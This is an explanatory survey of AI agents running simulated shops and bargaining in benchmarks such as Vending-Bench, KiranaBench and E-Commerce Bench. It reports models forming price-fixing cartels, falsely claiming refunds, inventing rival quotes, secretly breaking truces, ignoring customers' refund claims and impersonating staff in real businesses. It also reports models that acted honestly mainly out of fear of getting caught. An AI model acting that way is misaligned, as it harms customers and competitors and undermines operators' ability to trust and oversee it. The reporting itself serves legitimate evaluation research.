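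The new test is much harsher because it scores only the cash left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, whereas the original also counted unsold stock. In Sonnet's best run on the original test, much of the net worth was unsold stock, which grew because Sonnet kept ordering more goods instead of selling what it had in storage. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more cash than it started with.

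Vending-Bench Arena puts several models into the same simulation. Each manages its own machine at the same location, Futurism reports, and the agents can email and trade with one another. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, which gives the agents a strong incentive to agree on prices.

Suppose two vending businesses buy the same drink for $1 a can and together sell 100 cans a day. If both charge $2, each sells 50 cans and makes $50. If one drops its price to $1.90, it sells all 100 and makes $90, while the other makes nothing until it cuts its own price. They can keep undercutting each other until neither makes much. Both would make more if they agreed to stay at $2, but each would make even more by secretly breaking the agreement. Such an agreement between competitors is called price-fixing, and the competitors who make it are a cartel.

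### Agents that got cheated

GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, trusted its suppliers too much. It overpaid for stock and prepaid a supplier that then went out of business. Prepayment had protected Claudius from its customers, but here GPT-5.1 was the customer, so it carried the risk.

Agents in the Arena also cheat each other. The Chinese model GLM-5 got a rival to reveal its strategy by posing as a teammate. The rival was acting on false context, since sharing a plan with a real teammate would have been sensible. It needed a way to find out who was on its team rather than more firmness.

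Claude Opus 4.8 was easier to cheat than Opus 4.7, the model it replaced. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on the day of the model's release in May, reports that the new model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership", more than Opus 4.6, the record holder in February, had on average at the end of a year.

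Opus 4.8 also negotiated badly, accepting supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. If Opus 4.7 paid 60 cents for a can that sells for $2, Opus 4.8 would pay $1.20. Its margin would be 80 cents instead of $1.40, so it would have to sell 75% more cans to make the same money.

Some of its failures had nothing to do with dishonest suppliers or rivals. It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced a Coke well above its competitors' and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, citing "premium positioning". It also rewrote the same strategy document around 100 times per run.

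### Why Opus 4.8 got worse

Andon Labs suspected that Opus 4.8 was thinking too much. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and a setting controls how much it writes. On the highest setting, it produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. This filled the context window faster, so the software compressed the agent's history more than twice as often, and the agent lost some detail each time. Opus 4.8 did much better on the next setting down.

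Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, though. On the lower setting, Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7 even though it wrote about as much reasoning and so presumably forgot about as much.

When training Opus 4.8, Anthropic also left out a part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, because it had found that this part contributed to misbehaviour. In a post on X collected by the site Backlist, Petersson wrote that the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model, explains the drop on Vending-Bench. He added that robustness against adversarial agents was "indeed" one of the ways Opus 4.8 failed.

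This explanation fits the money sent to scam suppliers very well. It is less useful for separating gullibility from ordinary incompetence, because the missing training covered both. For example, an agent that leaves its machine empty loses sales without being deceived. So weakness against dishonest agents was one cause of the lower balances, but nobody has published how much of the drop it explains.

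### The best results so far

The best average balance on Vending-Bench has roughly doubled since the second version came out.

| Model | Date | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,017 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Held the record in June 2026 | More than $8,017 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |

The figures for the first two models come from *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's document, and match the rounded ones in Futurism. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists Opus 4.7 as the record holder in June. Claude Fable 5, a newer model, fell well short of that record at every reasoning setting, so newer models don't reliably run the simulated business better. Even the latest record is a small fraction of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks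 a strong human strategy could earn in the simulated year.

It isn't clear whether Opus 5 earned its $11,182 alone or in the Arena. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both describe the sum as the result of a year of competition. Vending Times names the competitors as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3.

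The solo test is the more likely source. TechRepublic also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won in the Arena, which makes it unlikely that Opus 5 had the highest average balance there, although a model can win most of the runs and still have a lower average. A model would also be unlikely to beat every earlier solo result in a market where rivals keep undercutting its prices.

If Opus 5 scored $11,182 while running alone in the simulation, it had no rivals to fix prices with or break promises to, so neither tactic contributed to that score. Lying to suppliers and ignoring customers could still have raised it.

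### Agents that did the cheating

Opus 4.6 was the first model to perform very well while also engaging in a lot of misconduct. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model avoided paying refunds and coordinated prices with rivals. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, all formed cartels, falsely claimed to have paid refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

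Opus 4.8 had dropped everything on that list except price-fixing, which it did less. In one run it considered whether other agents could report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It later threatened a price war against a competitor that had strayed from the agreed prices. When it turned down a dishonest plan, it usually seemed worried about the consequences. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes it as "scared of getting caught". Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the year before, had given ethical reasons for staying honest.

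This contrast is tentative, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produces its decision. But if it is right, an agent that stays honest because it expects a penalty has no reason to stay honest in a shop where nobody checks.

Fable 5 went back to lying, falsely telling a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a rival depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could control his prices. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement under the name of "market stabilization".

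In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The difference could be due to chance, because with so few runs, two models equally inclined to collude would show a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Even so, Andon Labs found that emails about coordinating prices made up more than twice as large a share of Fable 5's messages as of Opus 4.8's.

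Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm it does, since a bluff to a supplier is harder to catch than a false insurance claim. A simpler possible explanation is that people often exaggerate rival offers when they bargain, so a model that has learned from human writing may treat this as normal business, whereas hardly anyone defends insurance fraud.

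Opus 5 also invented rival quotes. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements anyway. It then broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. According to a Japanese summary of the results by TechFeed, Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which both competitors undercut Kimi K3. In the example with the two drinks machines, a week of secret cheating like that would earn the cheat $630 instead of $350, a gain of $280.

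Counts of broken truces are hard to interpret, partly because they depend on how many deals an agent makes. Customers also benefit when an agent breaks a deal to keep prices high. GPT-5.6 Sol also proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, so this behaviour isn't limited to Anthropic's models.

Withholding refunds is a clearer case of wrongdoing, because it hurts customers with valid complaints. Across six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' emails would save money and tokens and that there was no clear penalty for doing so. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 didn't falsely promise refunds, though Opus 4.6 had.

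Opus 5 didn't gain much from this. GPT-5.6 Sol paid about $108 more per run in refunds, which is about 1% of the $11,182 record, and still won. A real shop would probably lose more than that from customers who never came back, but in the simulation a bad reputation may not reduce an agent's sales. If so, the simulation makes ignoring complaints look like a better business decision than it is.

### Does an agent that resists lies also tell more of them?

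Opus 4.7 was dishonest and hard to cheat, whereas Opus 4.8 was much more honest but easy to cheat. The two models also differed in a part of their training that Anthropic had linked to misbehaviour. This might suggest that an agent can't learn to resist being cheated without becoming more dishonest itself, but it does not prove it.

An agent that practises business against liars, and is rewarded for the money it ends up with, can learn to check what suppliers claim. It can just as easily learn that lying is a normal way to do business. Andon Labs thinks models misbehave when their training environment has rewarded them for it. If that is right, the problem comes from rewarding profit without penalising the agent's own lies, and practice against dishonest agents would be harmless if developers added that penalty.

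Comparing one pair of models can't settle this, because Opus 4.8 may differ from Opus 4.7 in many other ways and the missing training also taught ordinary business skills. Other models also fit the pattern badly. Fable 5 was more dishonest than Opus 4.8 but finished behind it in the Arena, while GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude in those five runs and finished ahead of both. An Arena result doesn't directly measure how well a model spots fraud, but GPT-5.5 could hardly have won if it had given thousands of dollars to fake wholesalers.

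The simulation's scoring can also make the two qualities look more connected than they are. An agent that never pays refunds counts as perfectly resistant to false refund claims, but only because it ignores all customers, including those telling the truth. An operator wants an agent that pays valid claims and refuses invented ones, and the total it pays out can't show whether it does.

A proper test would compare versions of one model that differ only in whether they were trained against dishonest agents and whether they were penalised for lying during training. Researchers would record separately how much money each version lost to scams and how many false statements it made. If the version with both kinds of training resisted scams and was honest, the link between Opus 4.7's two traits would be an accident of how Anthropic trained it.

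Anthropic's own test results are more favourable to its models. The company described Opus 4.6 as well-aligned, with misbehaviour about as rare as in its predecessor except for increases in a few areas. It later reported that Opus 4.8 deceived people much less than Opus 4.7 did, which agrees with Andon Labs' findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit. It also reports that Opus 5 improved at resisting prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads).

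If the audit results carried over to shops, Opus 5 would be evidence that firmness and honesty can improve together. The broken truces and unpaid refunds make that doubtful. Both sets of results may still be accurate, since an audit covers many kinds of situations and very few resemble a year-long contest for money in which nobody enforces the rules. The contest is more relevant to someone who wants to put a model in charge of a shop.

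### What the instructions asked for

The agents were following orders to some extent. For the simulated year, Andon Labs prompted them to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. TechRepublic reports that their mission in the Arena was to make more money than the other models. A person given those instructions at the start of a board game would lie to the other players without hesitation, though an employee given them at work might reasonably ask whether they included breaking the law.

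So the results partly measure how a model interprets a reckless instruction. This is useful to know because operators do write careless prompts, and Anthropic's first shop prompt asked for profits without any published rules on honesty. But the results don't show that the same models would form cartels if told to make a profit honestly. TechRepublic points to the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI agents that manage other agents, where a clear instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.

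This would be easy to test on Vending-Bench by adding one sentence that forbids lies and price agreements, then comparing the number of cartels and the final balances with and without it. If the balances hardly changed, operators would have little reason to leave the sentence out. Opus 5 saved only small sums on refunds, which suggests that honesty might not cost much.

An agent might not follow the instruction to be honest for a whole year. Within days, Claudius ignored its own plan to stop giving discounts, and Seymour Cash gave up a sensible rule during a single argument. An agent told not to fix prices would have to keep refusing through hundreds of emails from rivals who suggest it.

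### Agents that know it is a test

The models often realise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". If an agent lies in the Arena only because it believes no real person will be harmed, its lies are closer to bluffing at poker than to fraud, and it might not lie in a real shop.

Awareness of being in a simulation doesn't always make the models behave worse. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it thought the simulation probably had a rule against it, and it wondered what punishment the designers might have programmed. A model that suspects a test may behave better or worse depending on what it thinks the test is for, so it is hard to tell whether the simulations exaggerate or understate the dishonesty.

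Andon Labs answers the poker comparison by arguing that people can reliably tell a video game from real life, while nobody has established that models can. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports this argument and notes that misconduct was more common in the Arena than in the solo test. The models knew that both were simulations, so that awareness alone can't explain the difference. Having rivals and being able to write to them must have mattered too.

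Agents have also been dishonest when running real businesses. Mona wrote to Stockholm's licensing officials under the names of Andon Labs employees, and an office agent forged an order confirmation. Neither stood to gain much, but both deceived real people to get a task done more easily. Opus 5 left its refund emails unanswered for roughly the same reason.

The Arena let agents complain to management about a rival. Every complaint got the same automatic reply, which said that management had received the report and might or might not act on it. Management never acted. A real operator can do better without knowing what the agent believes about its surroundings. For example, payment software can refund every customer whose drink got stuck, whether or not the agent thinks the customer exists.

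## Simulated shops compared with a competent manager

An agent's balance on Vending-Bench reflects both money lost to liars and money lost through bad management. Several other simulations from 2026 make the second kind of loss easier to measure, because most of them contain little or no deliberate deception. Most also have a simple program run the same shop by fixed rules. Such a program can't be talked into anything, and it usually made more money than the language models.

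### A neighbourhood shop in Delhi

*KiranaBench* (Churiwal, Arora and colleagues, 2026) simulates a *kirana*, a small Indian general store, for 30 days. A single model fills all four jobs: manager, cashier, bookkeeper, and a helper who takes deliveries and stocks the shelves. The manager can read the shop's accounts but has to ask the others what they did that day. About 350 customers come in daily, and about 65 of them bargain, complain or ask for credit. Software fixes what each customer will pay, so customers push for lower prices but don't try to deceive the shop.

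The scripted shopkeeper reorders a product when less than three days' stock is left, buys dry goods from the cheapest supplier and never sells below cost. In the shop with no manager, the staff keep working until the shelves are empty.

| Who managed the shop | Average profit over 30 days (rupees) |
|---|---|
| Scripted shopkeeper | 103,434 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13,683 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −3,730 |
| Nobody | −114,995 |
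| LFM2.5-8B | −126,554 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −193,411 |

The best model, Qwen3.8, earned about an eighth of the scripted shopkeeper's profit, but that overstates how much worse it was at trading. Every shop pays Rs 4,157 a day for rent, wages and other running costs, or about Rs 125,000 over the month. Before those costs, Qwen3.8 made about Rs 138,000, or 61% of the scripted shopkeeper's roughly Rs 228,000. The goods carry margins of roughly 5 to 18%, so a manager who is only somewhat worse at buying and pricing can lose most of the profit.

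Two models did worse than no manager at all. Churiwal and colleagues explain that a model that keeps ordering keeps paying for goods it cannot sell. The shop has to accept whatever it ordered, and it loses anything that doesn't fit in the storeroom the same night. The explanation fits the behavior of gpt-oss-20b, which placed the same bulk order with two suppliers and paid for both deliveries. In another run, a duplicate order for Rs 160,657 arrived when the till held only Rs 75,080, so the bill went overdue and the shop lost that supplier. So gpt-oss-20b paid for the surplus on top of the same running costs as the unmanaged shop.

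The explanation fits LFM2.5 less well. On the first day it wrote to a supplier that doesn't exist, received a reply listing the real ones, and noted that the messaging system might be faulty. On most later days, its only action was to go home at opening time. Because it did so little, its loss was close to that of the unmanaged shop.

Haggling did little harm to the two better models, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. They made a sale below cost only once every five to ten days, although dozens of customers came to the counter every day. These customers wanted a few rupees off a grocery bill, so the test was much milder than the one in Anthropic's office. Other mistakes didn't involve customers. Gemma's helper once wrote that it was taking everything from the dairy van but entered a quantity of zero for every item, so the shop had no milk that day.

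The four models are small and open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computer. Each ran only three simulated months, and Gemma's results ranged from a profit of Rs 37,226 to a loss of Rs 40,762. The scripted shopkeeper also had the advantages of reading the stock directly and always writing to suppliers in their own language. The language advantage probably explains little of Qwen3.8's shortfall, because suppliers rejected only 5% of its emails over language.

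### Fifteen stronger models

More capable models also do much worse than a good program. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 of them $80,000 each to run a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses in several countries. The products and supplier offers came from real Alibaba listings. Each model ran the shop ten times, and 51% of all runs lost money. Only four models kept their starting capital in every run.

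Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average, ending with $188,488, while the best program written by experts ended with $436,195. After subtracting the starting money, the program made a profit of $356,195, more than three times Gemini's $108,488. The program used only information that the models could also get. But the experts had built the marketplace and presumably knew which information was worth collecting, so a good manager who was new to it might earn less.

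The better models reinvested what they earned, which allowed Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to spend between 150% and 199% of their starting capital on stock over the run. Qwen 3.7 Max spent only 22% and left the rest idle while the shop's daily costs continued. MiniMax M3 spent more but bought goods that sold slowly, as Luna did with candles in San Francisco. One GPT-5.5 run had no cash by day 19 and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It recovered by selling off the slow products and pausing its advertising, so a shop can survive a bad order if the agent notices in time.

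Different pricing strategies worked as long as the price covered the full cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned an average margin of 52% and sold about two thirds of its stock, while GPT-5.6 Sol earned 39% and sold 94%. MiniMax M2.5 earned 12% and sold less than 40%. In one run, it charged the same price in every country despite having identified differences in shipping and tariffs, and 98 of its 142 orders sold for less than they had cost to deliver.

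MiniMax M2.5 also paid an average of $51,750 in fines for selling in markets without the required approvals. It finished with $20,856, a loss of $59,144, and the fines equal almost nine tenths of that loss. Software that blocked a product's listing until it was approved would have prevented the fines, but better haggling or more firmness with customers would not.

Turning more enquiries into sales did not guarantee profit either. Claude Opus 4.8 converted 84% of buyers' enquiries, the highest rate, but finished far behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, which converted 57%.

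Pan and colleagues also ran scripted programs that each did one thing badly, which allows a rough comparison between gullibility and poor pricing. A program that treated every market rumour as true ended with $6,600 less than one that checked the evidence. A program that priced its goods close to cost ended with $108,400 less than one that covered all its costs, a gap about sixteen times as large. The rumours weren't aimed at the shop, so a determined fraudster could do more harm than they did. But an operator who guards only against fraud may overlook larger losses from poor pricing.

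### A year of online trading

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run up to four online stores for a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of about ¥1.43 million over five runs, and Qwen3.5-Plus with about ¥1,100. Ten of the 90 runs went bankrupt. The results rank the models against one another, so they don't show how much a competent manager would have made.

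Many agents had trouble with the timing of payments. They paid for stock immediately, but the platform held customers' money for nine days after shipping, and the agents then had to withdraw it. A run ended if the bank account was overdrawn for ten days in a row. Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had arrived. Agents were overdrawn on 177 days in total, and on 66 of those they could have covered the shortfall by withdrawing money already in their platform wallet.

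In this simulation, 152 of the 576 suppliers are fraudulent, but avoiding them didn't decide the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 18% of its purchasing budget with fraudulent suppliers and still came first, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent 0.1% and came eighth. Most of these frauds involve somewhat inflated prices or partial deliveries, so a shop that sells well can survive them. The agents fell for crude offers of paid membership only three times in 90 runs, although one such offer had cost Opus 4.8 over $9,000 in Vending-Bench.

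The honest suppliers bargain in six styles. Software sets their prices, and a language model only puts the decisions into words, so an agent can't talk a supplier below its secret lowest price. Fan and colleagues score the agent on how much of the gap between the normal retail price and that lowest price it wins. Paying the retail price scores 0, paying the lowest price scores 1, and accepting the first quote scores about 0.5.

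Agents scored 0.690 on average against the easiest type of supplier and 0.639 against the "adversarial" type, which concedes slowly and writes in a hostile tone but doesn't cheat. For an item that retails for ¥199.75 and has a supplier minimum of ¥101.27, an agent would pay about ¥132 to the easiest supplier and ¥137 to the adversarial one, compared with roughly ¥150 if it took the first quote. The choice of model mattered about four times as much as the type of supplier.

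An agent gets the first 0.5 without bargaining, so the difference is a little larger than it looks. Counting only what agents won by bargaining, they did 27% worse against adversarial suppliers. They also tended to buy from other suppliers instead. Of the honest suppliers, 11% were adversarial, but these received under 5% of the money spent with honest suppliers. The scores may therefore leave out some of the hardest negotiations.

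The agents also learned little from earlier deals. When reordering the same item from the same supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of pushing the price down over the year. They had a notebook for recording earlier prices, but only 2% of their actions used it.

Fan and colleagues describe *MerchantBench*, another simulated year of online selling, as leaving out both bargaining and dishonest suppliers. Churiwal and colleagues report that the benchmark's agents kept their businesses running but earned far less than a competent operator would.

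### Good notes and bad orders

A buyer for a fruit and vegetable wholesaler can do damage that appears only weeks later, because a restaurant that receives less than it ordered may order less the next month without complaining. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulation built around such effects. A model does the buying for 90 days and serves walk-in shoppers and six restaurant and catering customers. It can also turn on an option that buys any goods missing from a customer's order at the local market, for about two and a half times the wholesale price.

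Each of six businesses runs in three versions. The first is a normal quarter. In the second, customers who receive short deliveries reduce their later orders. The third adds a cheap supplier that becomes unreliable from day 21. The buyer sees the same information on the first day of all three, so it can only tell which version it is in by noticing what happens later.

Across the 18 combinations of business and version, a fixed buying rule made an average of $6,412 per quarter. The rule estimates demand from the past two weeks, orders from the cheapest supplier and holds a day and a half of spare stock. The 16 models played a total of 859 quarters, and only three beat the rule on average. GPT-6 Astra did best, making $7,749. That was $1,337 more than the rule made, but running the model cost $213 of the difference. Eight models lost money. A more elaborate program based on wholesalers' practices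 made $10,795, more than any model.

Most of these agents bought too little, the opposite of what happened in Delhi. The nine models that Bansal and colleagues examined closely bought between 5% and 42% less than the fixed rule, and the runs that bought less also earned less. Part of the problem is that sales records understate demand when a product runs out. If a shop sells 9 kg of potatoes on a day when it has none for half its opening hours, customers probably wanted about 18 kg. Mona's café was an extreme case in November because it stocked no buns, so its sales records showed no demand for them.

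But the agents often ordered too little even when their own notes showed that they needed more stock. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model had written down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days running, kept placing small orders, and ran out on nine of the next ten days.

The models reacted to lost customers in much the same way. Short deliveries drove customers away in 323 quarters, and the models wrote down the connection in 69 of them. In just 12 of those 69 quarters, they also protected all six customers within three days of writing it down.

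Forgetting, persuasion or both may have contributed to Claudius soon abandoning its plan to stop giving discounts in Anthropic's office. In the simulation, the software showed the model its notebook every morning and nobody pleaded with it, yet it still often failed to act on its notes, so an agent can evidently drop a good plan without either cause.

### Do limits and rules help?

Bansal and colleagues then tried to improve one open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, by adding instructions in stages and finally training it further. They tested it on a single business and counted any run that broke down before day 90 as a loss of $25,000.

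| Set-up | Runs | Runs completed | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting instructions | 9 | 7 | −$8,599 |
| Plus a formula for hidden demand and general buying advice | 12 | 7 | −$15,188 |
| Plus limits on tool calls and on arithmetic by hand | 6 | 6 | −$967 |
| Plus a firm rule to protect customers and a cap on stock | 12 | 11 | +$1,216 |
| Plus further training | 12 | 12 | +$2,419 |

The largest gain came from telling the model to make no more than about 15 tool calls, such as orders, in one response and to use the database for arithmetic. These instructions mainly stop the model from writing so much that the run breaks down, and they don't restrict how much it spends. Without them, the seven runs that didn't break down averaged about −$8,200, so roughly half of the $14,200 improvement came from avoiding the penalty for breakdowns. The other half may reflect better buying, but only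 six runs support that explanation.

The next two rules added $2,183, which is less than the statistical uncertainty in the comparison. Together, they improved the average result by $10,616 when short deliveries drove customers away, but lowered it by $9,346 in normal quarters, because protecting every order, like insurance, costs money even when little goes wrong.

The wording of the customer rule seems to have mattered a lot. An earlier version told the model to keep the protection on unless local prices made it "clearly uneconomic". When the researchers restored that exception, the model again switched protection on and off item by item. Short deliveries rose from 8 kg to 456 kg a quarter, and the average result over 12 runs was a loss of $4,473. An exception that depends on the agent's own judgment leaves it room to justify dropping the protection, even when nobody is trying to persuade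 it.

In the further training, the model replayed the last weeks of old quarters many times and received a reward when it earned more than the original buyer. The gain in the table depends on one run of the untrained model that broke down; among completed runs, the untrained model did slightly better. The researchers therefore compared both versions on a sixth business they had set aside, running each for 12 quarters. The average loss shrank from $5,984 to $4,495 with training, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

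The change in behaviour was clearer. The trained model switched protection off once per quarter on average, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained model, and it lost more than $10,000 in one quarter instead of three. In the untrained model's worst quarter, nobody tried to persuade it, but one normal order for onions after a short delivery led it to treat protection as a waste of money. It switched protection off 31 times in two days, left customers short by 441 kg and lost $13,913.

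The cap on stock may have hurt this last business. Under it, the model was supposed to hold no more than it could sell before an item's price dropped, which for many products meant two days' worth. The trained model held less than a day's stock on average, although suppliers took 1.3 days to deliver, and it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases.

All of these limits were instructions in a prompt, so the study provides direct evidence about written rules but only indirect evidence about limits enforced by software. Software that blocked the agent from switching off the protection would have prevented the onion episode, but the shop would also have kept paying for protection in every normal quarter.

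### Losses that need no persuader

Some of the real shops would probably have lost money even if every customer and supplier had been honest and undemanding. Nobody talked Luna into its candles, Mona into missing the bread deadline or Claudius into pricing tungsten cubes without checking their cost. Journalists did, however, talk the agents into The Wall Street Journal's free-for-alls.

The simulations can't show how much of a real shop's loss was unforced, because the gap between agent and program varies so much with the model and the market. An operator could estimate it by applying a fixed buying rule to the shop's own records and comparing the resulting orders and prices with the agent's. The records would need to include the hours when each item was out of stock, because otherwise the rule would treat the lack of sales during those hours as a lack of demand.

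## Bargaining experiments with AI buyers and sellers

When a real shop sells something too cheaply, it's often hard to tell whether the seller bargained badly or the customer bargained well, because nobody can run the same sale twice. In a bargaining experiment, researchers can repeat a sale and change only the buyer, the seller or the budget.

### Sellers that know what they paid

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models haggle over cars, electronics and houses. The list prices are real, and the model GPT-4o estimated what the seller had paid for each item. Both agents know the list price, but only the seller knows the cost and only the buyer knows the budget. The seller is told to get the highest price it can without selling below cost, and the buyer is told to pay as little as possible without exceeding the budget. They exchange messages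 until the buyer accepts or walks away, or 30 rounds have passed.

Each pair of models bargained over 50 products at five budgets. One of the paper's sample products is a Toyota Camry with a list price of $26,995 and a cost of $21,596.

| Buyer's budget | Amount for the Camry | Seller's profit if the buyer spends it all |
|---|---|---|
| 120% of list price | $32,394 | $10,798 |
| List price | $26,995 | $5,399 |
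| Halfway between cost and list price | $24,295.50 | $2,699.50 |
| Cost | $21,596 | $0 |
| 80% of cost | $17,276.80 | −$4,319.20 |

At the lowest budget, no price can satisfy both agents' rules, so they should end the conversation without a deal. Zhu and colleagues included this budget to test whether the agents would do so.

| Model | Sold below cost, as seller | Exceeded the budget, as buyer |
|---|---|---|
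| o4-mini | 0.31% | 2.98% |
| o3 | 0.46% | 2.73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.50% | 1.69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71% | 2.18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.87% | 0.53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.79% | 0.36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.14% | 4.78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.75% | 6.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.91% | 11.76% |

These are shares of all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal. If every pairing ran as planned, each model was the seller 2,250 times, so o4-mini sold below cost about seven times and Qwen2.5-7B about 178 times. GPT-4o read the conversations to extract the prices and decide whether the buyer had agreed, so one or two of o4-mini's seven below-cost sales may be misreadings.

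Most sellers broke their rule against selling at a loss more often when the buyer's budget was below cost. Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of those cases. o4-mini also sometimes sold at a loss at that budget, though it never did at any other. Few people haggle for long over a car they can't afford, so the overall rates are probably higher than an ordinary dealer would see.

All of these sellers had the exact cost of the item and a written rule against selling below it, both of which the agent in Anthropic's first shop lacked. This was nearly enough to keep the stronger models from selling at a loss, but the weaker ones still did.

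### How a compromise ends below cost

The Camry example shows how a seller can end up breaking its rule. The car's figures come from the paper, but the conversation is invented.

The buyer has a budget of $17,276.80 and opens at $15,000. The seller asks for $26,500. After ten rounds of concessions, the buyer offers $17,000 and the seller asks for $22,000. The seller suggests splitting the difference, and the buyer accepts $19,500. The seller loses $2,096, and the buyer is $2,223.20 over budget.

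Splitting the difference works when the buyer's budget is higher than the seller's cost, because any price between the two suits both sides. Here the budget is lower than the cost, so every price in between breaks both rules by exceeding the budget and falling below the cost. Neither agent knows the other's limit, but each could have avoided the mistake by comparing $19,500 with its own limit. In this experiment, a deal closes when the buyer accepts the price in the seller's latest message, so a seller can lose money only at a price it has stated itself.

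The seller may also treat ending without a deal as a failure, although walking away would have left it $2,096 better off. The prompt in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a later negotiation test, explicitly states that a buyer scores zero for no deal and less than zero for a deal beyond its limit.

### Overpaying, stalling and settling early

A shop's agent also buys things, so AI buyers' mistakes matter too. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives an example from the research in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually costs $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount but committed the buyer to paying $900.

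Some buyers paid more than the list price, mostly at the highest budget and only with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models. Zhu and colleagues read some of these conversations and found that the seller had often asked about the budget early on. The buyer revealed it, although its instructions advised against this, and the seller then set a price to match. A Camry buyer who mentions having $32,394 could pay thousands of dollars more than the list price.

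After the seller had named its final price, other buyers kept asking for a lower one until the 30 rounds ran out. These deadlocks were most common among weaker models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. They waste computing time, but the shop keeps its stock.

Buyers with more money also settled sooner. The average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets, and buyers with the least money got the larger discounts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents with generous budgets bargain less hard. Part of the gap may arise because a buyer who can't afford the list price can only buy at a discount. Comparing a budget at list price with one 20% above it would be fairer, since neither requires a discount.

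### Weak sellers lose more than weak buyers

With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points. The discount therefore depended much more on the seller's firmness than on the buyer's skill. This is encouraging for operators, who can choose their agent but not their customers. However, the buyers were instructed only to bargain well, so the result may not hold for customers who invent company rules or forge board papers.

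A weak seller's profit also falls by more than the headline figure. DeepSeek-R1 got an average of 6.11% off when it bought from itself and 17.35% off when it bought from GPT-3.5, paying 14.13% less in total. That reduction is lost revenue, although the paper and Stanford HAI both call it lost profit. Because the seller's costs stay the same, the profit on the Camry would fall from about $3,750 at the first discount to $715 at the second, a drop of 81%.

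Being firm can also lose sales. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but closed relatively few deals, so several less demanding sellers earned more in total. GPT-4.1 best balanced profit per sale with the number of deals, and made 13.3 times the total profit of GPT-3.5.

### A market full of advertisements

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how agents choose between competing sellers. They built a simulated market at Microsoft in which each customer and each business has its own agent. If a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music, for example, the customer's agent searches a directory, asks restaurants about their menus and prices, receives offers and pays for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

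A purchase is worth twice the average price of the items if it meets all the customer's requirements, and nothing if it misses any. The customer's gain is that value minus the price paid. If flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who wants a restaurant with music gains $12 by paying $10 at a suitable one and loses $10 by paying the same at one without music.

When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

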